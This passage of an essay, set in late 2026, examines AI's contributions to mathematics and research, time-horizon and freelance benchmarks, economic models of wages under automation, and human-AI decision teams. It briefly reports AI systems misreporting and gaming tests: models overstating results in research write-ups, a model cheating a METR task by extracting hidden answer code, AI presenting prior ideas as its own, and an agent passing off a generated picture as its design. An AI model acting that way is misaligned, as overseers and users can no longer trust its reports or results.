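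Repeated zeros are hard to imitate with whole numbers, because finding them involves differentiation, which doesn't apply to whole numbers in the ordinary sense. Alpöge and Claude used a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, so that each link partly served the purpose of a repeated zero. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X links, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

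In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge saw that two quite different ideas might combine in a simplified setting, and he guided the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". His timeline begins with a method OpenAI had announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so one company's AI result built on another's. He says he announced the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics in it.

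No experiment shows how far either would have got alone, but an earlier attempt offers an imperfect comparison. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a staff member challenged an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis that summer. Claude failed, but it built on mathematicians' earlier ideas to raise the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Between August and November, the project gained Alpöge's guidance and OpenAI's method, and Claude may have improved too, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these changes.

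It is also too early to say how original the proof is. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize such problems partly because a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains ideas that are useful elsewhere. The chain of theta lifts looks like a new connection, but whether it is also a new type of mathematics will depend on what others do with it.

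Missing citations make originality even harder to judge. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that AI tends to present every idea as its own, and that she and her colleagues had recognised very similar ideas in the literature. She said a person who knew of that work and didn't cite it would be guilty of malpractice. People also still build on machine results, and Quanta Magazine (2026) noted that they substantially improved OpenAI's arrangement of points within weeks.

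### Research without a set problem

People had posed each of these problems, and a proof is either valid or not. Much research starts without a set problem and has no such clear test of success. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested two models on a more open-ended task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Researchers had recently invented a better method for training AI models. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the method, to devise one as good. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%. For example, if the human method had raised a score from 40 to 60, Sol's would have raised it to 43 and Fable 5's to 40.4.

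Both models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether models can invent such a method themselves.

This is the sort of test needed to assess Felin and Holweg's argument. The models could run experiments and create new data, and they still chose unproductive ideas. However, the human figure comes from a method that Epoch AI selected because it had worked. Most researchers with the same budget would presumably have found nothing as good. A fairer baseline would be the typical result among a group of these researchers given the same problem.

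In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions on which the original authors had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those authors rejected both resulting papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors may have preferred their own approach. Still, the result fits what happened when people carried out the machine's research proposals. In each case, the machine's work was competent or attractive at one stage but disappointing as finished research.

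Differences in feedback probably explain much of the contrast with mathematics. A system that searches for a proof can discard a wrong step as soon as a checker rejects it, and can make a great many attempts. An experiment on a training method costs money and gives a noisy result, and no program can check whether a paper is worth reading. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams says the same systems might struggle to plan a wedding, and he and Yudkowsky could both be right.

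Finding the question is often the larger part of research. First Proof tests AI on questions that mathematicians took from their own unpublished work, but these mathematicians think that most modern research is about working out what the question is. Anthropic (2026) agrees, and concludes that tests of AI will have to move toward measuring this ability. The questions behind the famous results of 2026 came from Erdős, Sogge and Riemann, who each saw that an answer would matter.

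Machines make smaller choices of this kind within a larger task. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* is an annotated transcript of a copy of Claude working for three and a half hours on the zeros of Riemann's function. Another copy of Claude had assigned it an idea to develop. It found that the idea led nowhere, used the same mathematical object in a different way, and reached a result by a route its instructions had not suggested. Choosing a route to a goal that someone else has set is still easier than choosing the goal, because the goal provides a way to judge the route.

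New concepts are harder to assess than new proofs. Évariste Galois, who died in 1832, introduced the idea of a group while studying equations. His main work appeared in print only in 1846, and mathematicians took decades more to find how much else the idea explained. If an AI system had invented an equally important concept in October 2026, nobody could have known its importance by December. So the lack of a celebrated machine-made concept is only weak evidence that machines can't invent one.

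### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a test that would avoid this wait by using an idea already known to be important. Developers would train a model only on text written in 1911 or earlier and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis also says that DeepMind's AlphaGo could not have invented a game as good as Go, although it played a move in 2016 that astonished experts.

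Most of the ingredients of general relativity existed by 1911. Einstein had realised in 1907 that a person falling freely doesn't feel their own weight. Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into a single geometry, Riemann and his successors had worked out the mathematics of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turned by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein saw that these belonged together and found the equations that joined them. Boden's categories overlap here, because he transformed physics largely by combining other people's work.

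The test would need a strict standard for success. Readers could easily overrate a few suggestive sentences about curved space, since they know what theory those sentences are supposed to lead to. Deriving the 43 arcseconds from the model's own equations would be much more convincing. The wording of the prompt also matters, because asking for a theory that links gravity with the geometry of space and time gives away the most difficult step, but without any hint the model might work on one of the many other problems that physicists had in 1911.

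Researchers, including economists at the University of Zurich, have already built models of roughly the right kind. Their Ranke-4B family, announced in December 2025, includes a model trained from scratch on text from before 1914. It is meant for studying how people of the period wrote and thought. No model with such a cutoff is known to have derived general relativity. Ranke-4B was trained on 80 billion tokens, a small fraction of what current frontier models are trained on, so a failure to derive the theory might only show that the model was too weak to do physics at all. Developers could strengthen its reasoning with modern exercises, but they would have to make sure that none of these contained a trace of later physics.

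Success would be very strong evidence that a machine can form a major new theory, but failure would be much harder to interpret, even if the model were powerful. A machine could fall short of Einstein and still have as much imagination as almost anyone. Every physicist in 1911 could read the same journals as Einstein, and even he needed eight years to get from his first insight to the final equations.

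## Whether human versatility keeps people needed at work

Very few jobs require Einstein's imagination, but nearly all bring surprises. A bookkeeper may spend most of the week entering invoices, then find that a supplier has gone bankrupt or that two customers have the same name. Many people expect such surprises to keep human workers in demand, however capable machines become.

### Tasks and jobs

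A task is a single piece of work, such as entering an invoice. A job is a collection of tasks that an employer pays one person to do, so a machine can take over a task without taking over the job. The labour economist David Autor gives the example of bank tellers. US banks installed hundreds of thousands of cash machines, which did the tellers' main task, yet the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent less time counting cash and more time advising customers. The number of tellers has fallen a long way since then, as customers have moved from branches to online banking.

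The argument from versatility goes like this:

1. Nearly every job contains parts that nobody foresaw, or that the people who do them can't fully explain.
2. Machines can't do those parts.
3. So people will stay in nearly every job.

Premise 1 is easy to accept, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone. An employer could combine the parts of ten jobs that machines can't do into one job and let nine people go. Even if machines never learn to handle surprises, the argument shows only that some people will keep their jobs, not how many.

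### From Fitts to Autor

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air-traffic control that listed what people and machines each did better. On this list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, generalising from particular cases, and using judgement. Machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating, and doing many things at once. Engineers still use "Fitts's list" to divide work between people and equipment.

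Machines have since taken over some of the work that Fitts listed as human strengths. Computers are now a better choice than people for storing large amounts of information for years, and neural networks recognise many patterns well. Whether people still have the advantage in improvisation and judgement is disputed. Fitts compared people with the machines of 1951, so his list can't show which human advantages are permanent.

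Autor offered a reason why some of them might last. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". For instance, people recognise a friend's face without being able to say how. In 2014 Autor called this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which jobs computers had not taken over. Programmers could automate only the work they could describe step by step, so people kept the tasks that required flexibility, judgement and common sense.

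This is Dreyfus's point about the driver on a wet bend, applied to the labour market, and it has the same weakness. Autor himself saw two ways around the paradox. Engineers can simplify the surroundings, as they do in warehouses, or they can let a machine learn from examples what nobody can explain. Large neural networks learn this way, so the existence of tacit knowledge is no longer enough to support premise 2, which also needs evidence from real work.

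### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how many paid projects an AI agent can finish without help. It uses 240 projects, including product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. Most are past work that the researchers bought from freelancers on Upwork. The professionals had spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project, and half of the projects had cost $200 or less.

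An agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent's rate was 2.5%. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

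Part of the rise is due to the agents having more time and resources. The early agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. The later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because it costs more to run.

In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. In another, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a misshapen 3D model that looked nothing like the picture.

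Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that 45.6% of the earliest agents' failures involved poor quality and 35.7% involved missing or unfinished work, in categories that overlap. These are mostly failures of ordinary craft, which is not quite what premise 2 predicts. But recognising good craft also depends partly on tacit knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues found that detailed checklists didn't work well, because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.25%. The judge made mistakes in the same area as the agents, since catching the false bathroom picture required opening the 3D file and looking at it.

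In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) object that the projects are too self-contained. The brief supplies everything the agent needs, no client changes their mind halfway through, and no company policy affects the work. Brand and Burnham expect that if agents could do nearly all such projects well, professionals would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers now do.

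The objection is sound, and it limits what either side can conclude. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with clients, because they couldn't standardise it. They therefore removed many of the surprises in premise 1, and neither a high score nor a low one can show directly how agents handle them. (Nor is 100% the human level, since a second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes do worse than the first.)

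Epoch AI has since tested agents on work that its own staff needed done. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which lead its general index of AI capabilities. This is compatible with the results of *CoworkerBench*, in which agents did better than people in simulated offices. Those people were on their first day in an unfamiliar job, while Epoch AI's standard comes from employees who know their work. Current agents may well do better than people at the start of a job and still do worse after a year, partly because most of them retain so little of what they learn on the job.

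### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses another measure. It asks skilled people to do a task and takes the time they need as its difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The time refers to the person, and the agent usually finishes much faster. METR runs each agent six times on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. A standard curve of this kind is

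p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

- t is the time a skilled person needs for the task.
- p(t) is the agent's chance of success.
- h is its 50% horizon, because p is one half when t = h.
- b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person that long, but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. If success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, those figures imply a slope, b, of about 0.8 and about a 26% chance that GPT-5 completes a task that takes a person eight hours. An employer who needs reliable work should care much more about the 80% horizon.

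Newer models have far longer horizons. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the number literally, because the test had few long tasks and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is now about a working week and that horizons double every 3.6 months. At 80% reliability, Claude Mythos, a model from the spring of 2026, has a horizon of three to four hours, according to gentic.news' *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End*.

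| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | about 12 h | – |
| Claude Mythos (spring 2026) | – | 3–4 h |
| GPT-6 Astra (autumn 2026) | about a working week | – |

The growth in time horizons is better established than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In June, METR (2026) reported that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended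 heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, in one case by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

An agent with a time horizon of a week may still be unable to do a programmer's job for a week. METR gives its human testers no more background than the agents get, so it compares agents with a new contractor, not with someone who has worked on the same program for years. Its standard tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The idea of a time horizon may not work at all outside software. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on freelance projects did not fall as the time humans needed for them rose. Agents still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as writing down the musical notes in a recording.

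METR's November update included some work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. By contrast, METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

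AI models may do far worse at ordinary work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend in the length of tasks that models can complete with data OpenAI and Google have published on how well their models do tasks for their own staff. Its ratios imply that the models have an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a person roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with 26.7 hours for the best models on METR's trend.

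The 26.7 hours is Naam's extrapolation from other benchmarks, so the contrast is less precise than it looks. Real requests also include some that nobody could fulfil, and if these made up more than a fifth of the total, even a perfect worker would have no 80% horizon. But 12 minutes is still far short of the three to four hours reported for Mythos, so agents seem to be much less dependable on messy work than on tidy tests. That is the best current evidence for premise 2, though it doesn't show that machines can't do messy work.

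### A shop with an AI manager

An AI agent named Luna manages Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco. According to blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company signed a three-year lease and handed the space over to Luna. The agent designed the shop, advertised for staff and interviewed applicants by phone. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna also handles stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Luna chose to sell board games, tote bags and books about AI. It also ordered more candles than the shop needed, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

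Staff at the café have had to correct odder mistakes by its AI agent, Mona. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

The exploding eggs fit the versatility argument, since people supplied the practical sense that the machine lacked. But the shop's division of work doesn't fit it. The agent plans, hires and sets prices, which most people would consider the more versatile part of the job, while people stock the shelves because robots still can't do it reliably. One shop, with no human-run shop for comparison, can't show how good a manager Luna is, but it does show that a firm may need people more for physical work than for their judgement.

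### When one bad step ruins the product

As of December 2026, Premise 2 is still true of much work, but of less work than a year earlier. If it eventually stops being true, people might keep their jobs for other reasons, which economists have worked out in some detail.

One of them comes from the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In some kinds of production, one bad step can ruin everything, so the quality of the product is the quality of all its steps multiplied together:

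Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If a product takes ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of going right, the product comes out right only 35% of the time, because 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Suppose the finished product is worth $1,000. A worker who makes the last step perfect raises the chance of success from 35% to 39%, which is worth about $39.

If machines do the other nine steps perfectly, the worker's 90% step gives a 90% chance of success. Making that step perfect adds 10 percentage points, or $100, which is more than twice what the same improvement was worth before. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb add in *O-Ring Automation* (2026) that workers can spend the time they save on the remaining steps and do them better. Automating part of a job can therefore raise the pay of the people who do the rest.

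The model works only if there is at least one step that machines don't do. But as the other steps become more reliable, employers have a stronger reason to automate that one too. When the other nine steps are perfect, replacing a worker who is 90% reliable with a machine that is 99% reliable adds $90 per product, compared with about $35 when the others are all at 90%. A worker also gets the extra value as pay only if few other people can do the same step. If millions can, competition will hold the wage down.

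### When machines are better at everything

Comparative advantage doesn't need a step that machines can't do. Suppose there are two goods, reports and lessons. (All the numbers are invented.)

| In one hour | Reports | or lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 30 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

As with the firm's letters, the machine is better at both teaching and writing reports. But each lesson it teaches means three fewer reports, while each lesson a person teaches means only half a report fewer, so people should teach.

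Suppose a town has 10 machine-hours and 50 person-hours a day, and wants 120 lessons taught. People teach 100 of them. The machines teach the other 20 in two hours and spend the remaining eight writing 240 reports. Without the people, the machines would need 12 hours for the lessons alone, two more than they have.

In this example, the price of machine time also determines a person's wage. Since machines teach some of the lessons, nobody will pay a person more for a lesson than the same lesson costs from a machine. If a machine-hour costs $100, a lesson costs $10 and a person earns $20 an hour. If the town gets so many machines that the price of a machine-hour falls to $1, the price of a lesson falls to 10 cents and the person's wage to 20 cents an hour.

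Those 20 cents still buy two lessons or six reports, as the $20 did, because the prices of lessons and reports have fallen too. They won't buy much food or rent unless machines also make those cheaper, and machines can't make more land in the middle of a city. An employer might not hire anyone even at that wage, because a desk and a few minutes of supervision would cost more than the work is worth. The people remain useful as the machines multiply, but whether they can live on their earnings depends on the scarcity of machine time and of everything else they need.

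### Restrepo's economy without bottlenecks

Pascual Restrepo of Yale develops this idea for a whole economy in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy can't keep growing without, from supplementary work, which it can. The argument runs roughly as follows:

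1. If people did any of the bottleneck work, a shortage of people would hold back growth, so it pays to automate all of it eventually.
2. People may keep some of the supplementary work.
3. Any firm could replace a person with enough computing power, so the person's wage settles at the cost of that computing power.
4. Computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, so the share of income that goes to workers approaches zero.

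The town illustrates step 4. The town's 50 person-hours are worth as much as 10 machine-hours. When the town has 10 machine-hours, workers receive half of all income. When it has 10,000, they receive about 0.1%, although their wage still buys as many lessons as before. If they all stopped working, the town would lose only that 0.1% of its income, which explains Restrepo's title.

His result therefore doesn't require wages to buy less than they do now. It does mean that most people would need income besides wages to share in the growth, for example from owning machines or from taxes on those who do. The result also depends on computing power continuing to grow. If energy or land limits that growth, machine-hours stay expensive, which holds up the wages of people who do similar work. But people also need energy and land, so they could still end up poorer.

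### Two futures for wages

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh consider the years before machines can do everything. They rank tasks by how much computation each requires. As computing improves, machines take over increasingly complex tasks, and the effect on wages depends on how many tasks machines still cannot do.

In one scenario, there is no limit to how complex tasks can get, and enough of the work people do is very complex. People can then always move to tasks that machines can't yet do, and wages can rise forever. In the other scenario, there is a most complex task that people can do. Machines can eventually do even that task, and wages collapse.

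Wages needn't fall steadily as machines take over more work. While machines still can't do some essential work, automation makes people more productive at it and raises their pay, much as in the O-ring model. But wages can fall long before machines can do everything if firms automate tasks faster than they build up equipment and other capital, because displaced workers then compete for the remaining tasks. Workers could therefore do well for years and then lose their gains quickly, so rising wages wouldn't show that versatility would protect them permanently.

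The scenario with no limit on how complex a task people can do is close to a mathematical version of the versatility argument, but the model can't show whether that scenario is true. Human brains are finite, so there is presumably some limit, though it may be high enough that machines can't reach it cheaply for a long time.

### Customers who want a person

People might also keep work because customers want a human being. Chess fans, for example, would rather watch Magnus Carlsen than two programs that could both beat him. Many people would presumably prefer a human priest, nurse or childminder even if a machine did the work equally well. This argument holds however good machines become, because a machine can't learn to be human. In the O-ring model, the customers' preference adds a step that only people can do.

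Some experiments support the idea that people value empathy more when they believe it comes from a person. In nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave people AI-written replies to their personal troubles, but told some participants that a person had written them. Those participants rated the replies as more empathetic, although only the label was different.

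Customers also give up human service when the alternative is cheaper or faster, as they did with lift operators and travel agents. The preference for people is probably strongest where customers are partly buying the relationship, and weakest where they mainly want a result, such as a correct tax return. Many jobs based on relationships could remain in a world of machines, but customers would need money to pay for them. Even a strong preference for people can support only a small number of jobs. Millions of people play chess, for example, but only a few make a living from it.

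### Employment so far

If AI is already replacing people, the effect should appear first in the occupations most exposed to it, those where language models can do a large share of the tasks. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford looked for this effect in payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of US workers. Their 2025 paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones after late 2022. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them with those tasks.

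ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but interest rates also rose that year, and technology firms began to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, which rules out problems that affect all of a firm's workers equally. They also found the pattern outside technology firms. This makes AI a more likely cause, though a firm short of money may still cut its youngest programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI.

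In January 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas also found that young people's employment had declined in exposed occupations. Fewer young people were entering these jobs, but layoffs had not risen comparably. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic measured exposure partly by what people use Claude for at work. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. People aged 22 to 25 found jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, but this difference was barely statistically significant.

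Other researchers have found no loss of jobs. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. Chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in any of these occupations, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved only about 3% of their working time. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of US occupations was changing only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT was released.

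These findings can be reconciled fairly easily. If workers aged 22 to 25 made up 8% of an occupation, a 16% fall in their number would reduce total employment in it by only 1.3%, which a study of all workers could easily miss. The Danish data also come from a period when people used chatbots, before agents could carry out long tasks by themselves. The data in all these studies end too early to show how the agents of late 2026 will affect employment.

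Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest an explanation for the difference between young and older workers. Language models learn best what people have written down, which is also most of what new graduates know. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, so Polanyi's paradox may still protect them for now. But people acquire much of that knowledge by doing beginners' tasks, and firms that leave those tasks to machines may later struggle to find people experienced enough to handle the surprises.

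## Whether human judgement stays necessary in decisions

Firms that run short of experienced staff will regret it only if people handle surprises better than machines do. The belief that decisions will always need human judgement combines three claims:

- People judge better than machines in situations that nobody foresaw.
- People catch machines' mistakes.
- People should have authority over important decisions, however good machines become.

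Experiments can test the claims about unforeseen situations and mistakes because those claims are about skill, and better machines could make them false. The claim about authority could still be true however skilful machines become, because it is about who has the right to decide.

### An aircraft without controls

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart over Iowa. The fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots couldn't move the rudder or any other control surface. The crew had no procedure for this, because engineers had thought it practically impossible. With help from an instructor who was on board as a passenger, they found they could steer a little by giving one wing engine more power than the other. After 44 minutes they crash-landed at Sioux City, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. In simulator tests afterwards, experienced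 pilots couldn't reliably land an aircraft in that condition.

The autopilots of 1989 could not have done what this crew did. But inspectors had helped cause the emergency by missing a fatigue crack in the engine. Other crews have caused disasters by mistake or on purpose. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew into a mountainside, killing all 150 people on board. Machines cause disasters too. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people after software repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. A fair comparison would also count the accidents that people and machines prevent, but most of those leave little record.

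The human advantage in this emergency didn't last. NASA engineers wrote software that steers with the engines alone, and in 1995 it landed an MD-11, a successor to the aircraft in the Iowa crash. The engineers could write it only because they now knew about the problem, so it doesn't show that a machine would cope with the next surprise. In experiments on unfamiliar cases, people have shown less of an advantage than the Iowa crew did. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2021 study of three difficult tasks, in which people working with an AI system did no better on examples unlike its training data than the system did alone. Those were classification problems, though, and didn't require people to invent a new method, as the Iowa crew had to.

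### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb use "judgement" in a narrower sense, to mean determining how much each possible outcome matters. They distinguish it from prediction, the part of a decision that fills in missing information. They expect machines to make prediction cheap, which would make human judgement more valuable.

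Suppose two couples are planning outdoor weddings and can each hire a marquee for $1,000. One couple would mind a wet wedding as much as losing $3,000, and the other as much as losing $10,000. Each couple should hire the marquee if the chance of rain multiplied by their own figure is more than $1,000.

| Chance of rain | Couple who would lose $3,000 | Couple who would lose $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
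| 5% | $150, don't hire | $500, don't hire |
| 20% | $600, don't hire | $2,000, hire |
| 60% | $1,800, hire | $6,000, hire |

When the chance of rain is 20%, the couples should make different choices even though they have the same forecast. But a better forecast would often move that chance close to 0% or 100%, where both couples should make the same choice. Better prediction can therefore make judgement matter less. Judgement matters most when people would disagree even with a perfect forecast, as when a treatment is certain to both lengthen a patient's life and cause pain.

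A machine can learn much of this judgement by asking people or observing their choices. A couple who hire the marquee when the forecast gives a 20% chance of rain must value a dry wedding at more than $5,000, if they believed the forecast. Agrawal and colleagues accept that a machine with enough examples could predict what people would decide. Language models already learn something similar, because developers train them partly on which answers people prefer. In the simulated offices of *CoworkerBench*, agents did about as well as professionals on discretion and fairness.

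This kind of learning has limits. Choices are hard to interpret when the machine doesn't know what people believed, and rare decisions provide few examples to learn from. When people disagree about what matters, the machine has no single answer to learn. Even if a machine perfectly predicted every voter's view of a new airport, somebody would still have to decide whose view should prevail.

### When people and machines decide together

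Even if machines usually judge better, a person might still improve the result by catching their errors. The largest test of this idea is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measures differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average of the team − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

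Human–AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger in decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In creative tasks, such as writing, the teams did better than either alone (g = 0.19). That gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was.

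The result also depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the human-AI team outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

| Correct answers | AI alone | People alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the difference came from the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well also know when to overrule the AI. If so, people are better at catching the AI's mistakes in subjects where they have less need of its help.

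These results don't mean that firms should always remove the person. Researchers can check after an experiment whether the person or the AI was better, but an employer has to know in advance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the systems were also mostly older classifiers. With more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, and only three experiments gave people and machines separate parts of the job.

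The same researchers have repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, which AI agents found and read. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Teams did better where they divided the work, but the studies differed in many other ways, so the division may not be the cause. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, although the results from a second AI agent, from a different model family, largely matched the first agent's results.

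How people and AI work together seems to matter too. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with an AI model. They improved even on problems the model couldn't solve alone, so they must have contributed something of their own. But in a second set of data, where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing on the cases it got wrong. An official who has to accept or reject a recommendation is much closer to the second arrangement.

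### The rise and decline of chess teams

Chess players were among the first to try such teams. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the computers had removed most of his advantage in calculation. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with a machine could matter more than skill at chess.

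Many writers then used chess as a model for the future of work. But chess programs kept improving, and people could usefully overrule them in fewer and fewer positions. In top correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days to think about a move, nearly all games now end in draws. Some players still contribute by choosing which lines to examine, but a person who overrules a modern program during an ordinary game is far more likely to make the move worse than better.

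Teams of humans and computers were a stage in the development of chess programs. Medicine or management may take much longer to go through the same stage, if they ever do, because chess has fixed rules and a program can play itself millions of times and always find out who won.

### Doctors with and without AI

In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. Many of the doctors apparently trusted their first impression over the model's answer. However, the researchers had written a careful prompt for GPT-4, while the doctors had no training in using the model.

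A second trial by the same group, published in 2025, tested 92 doctors on how they would treat patients rather than on diagnosis. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by about 6.5 percentage points, to roughly the level of GPT-4 alone. In both trials, somebody had already written down the relevant facts. A doctor in a clinic has to notice that a patient is limping, or that the patient's husband is answering all the questions.

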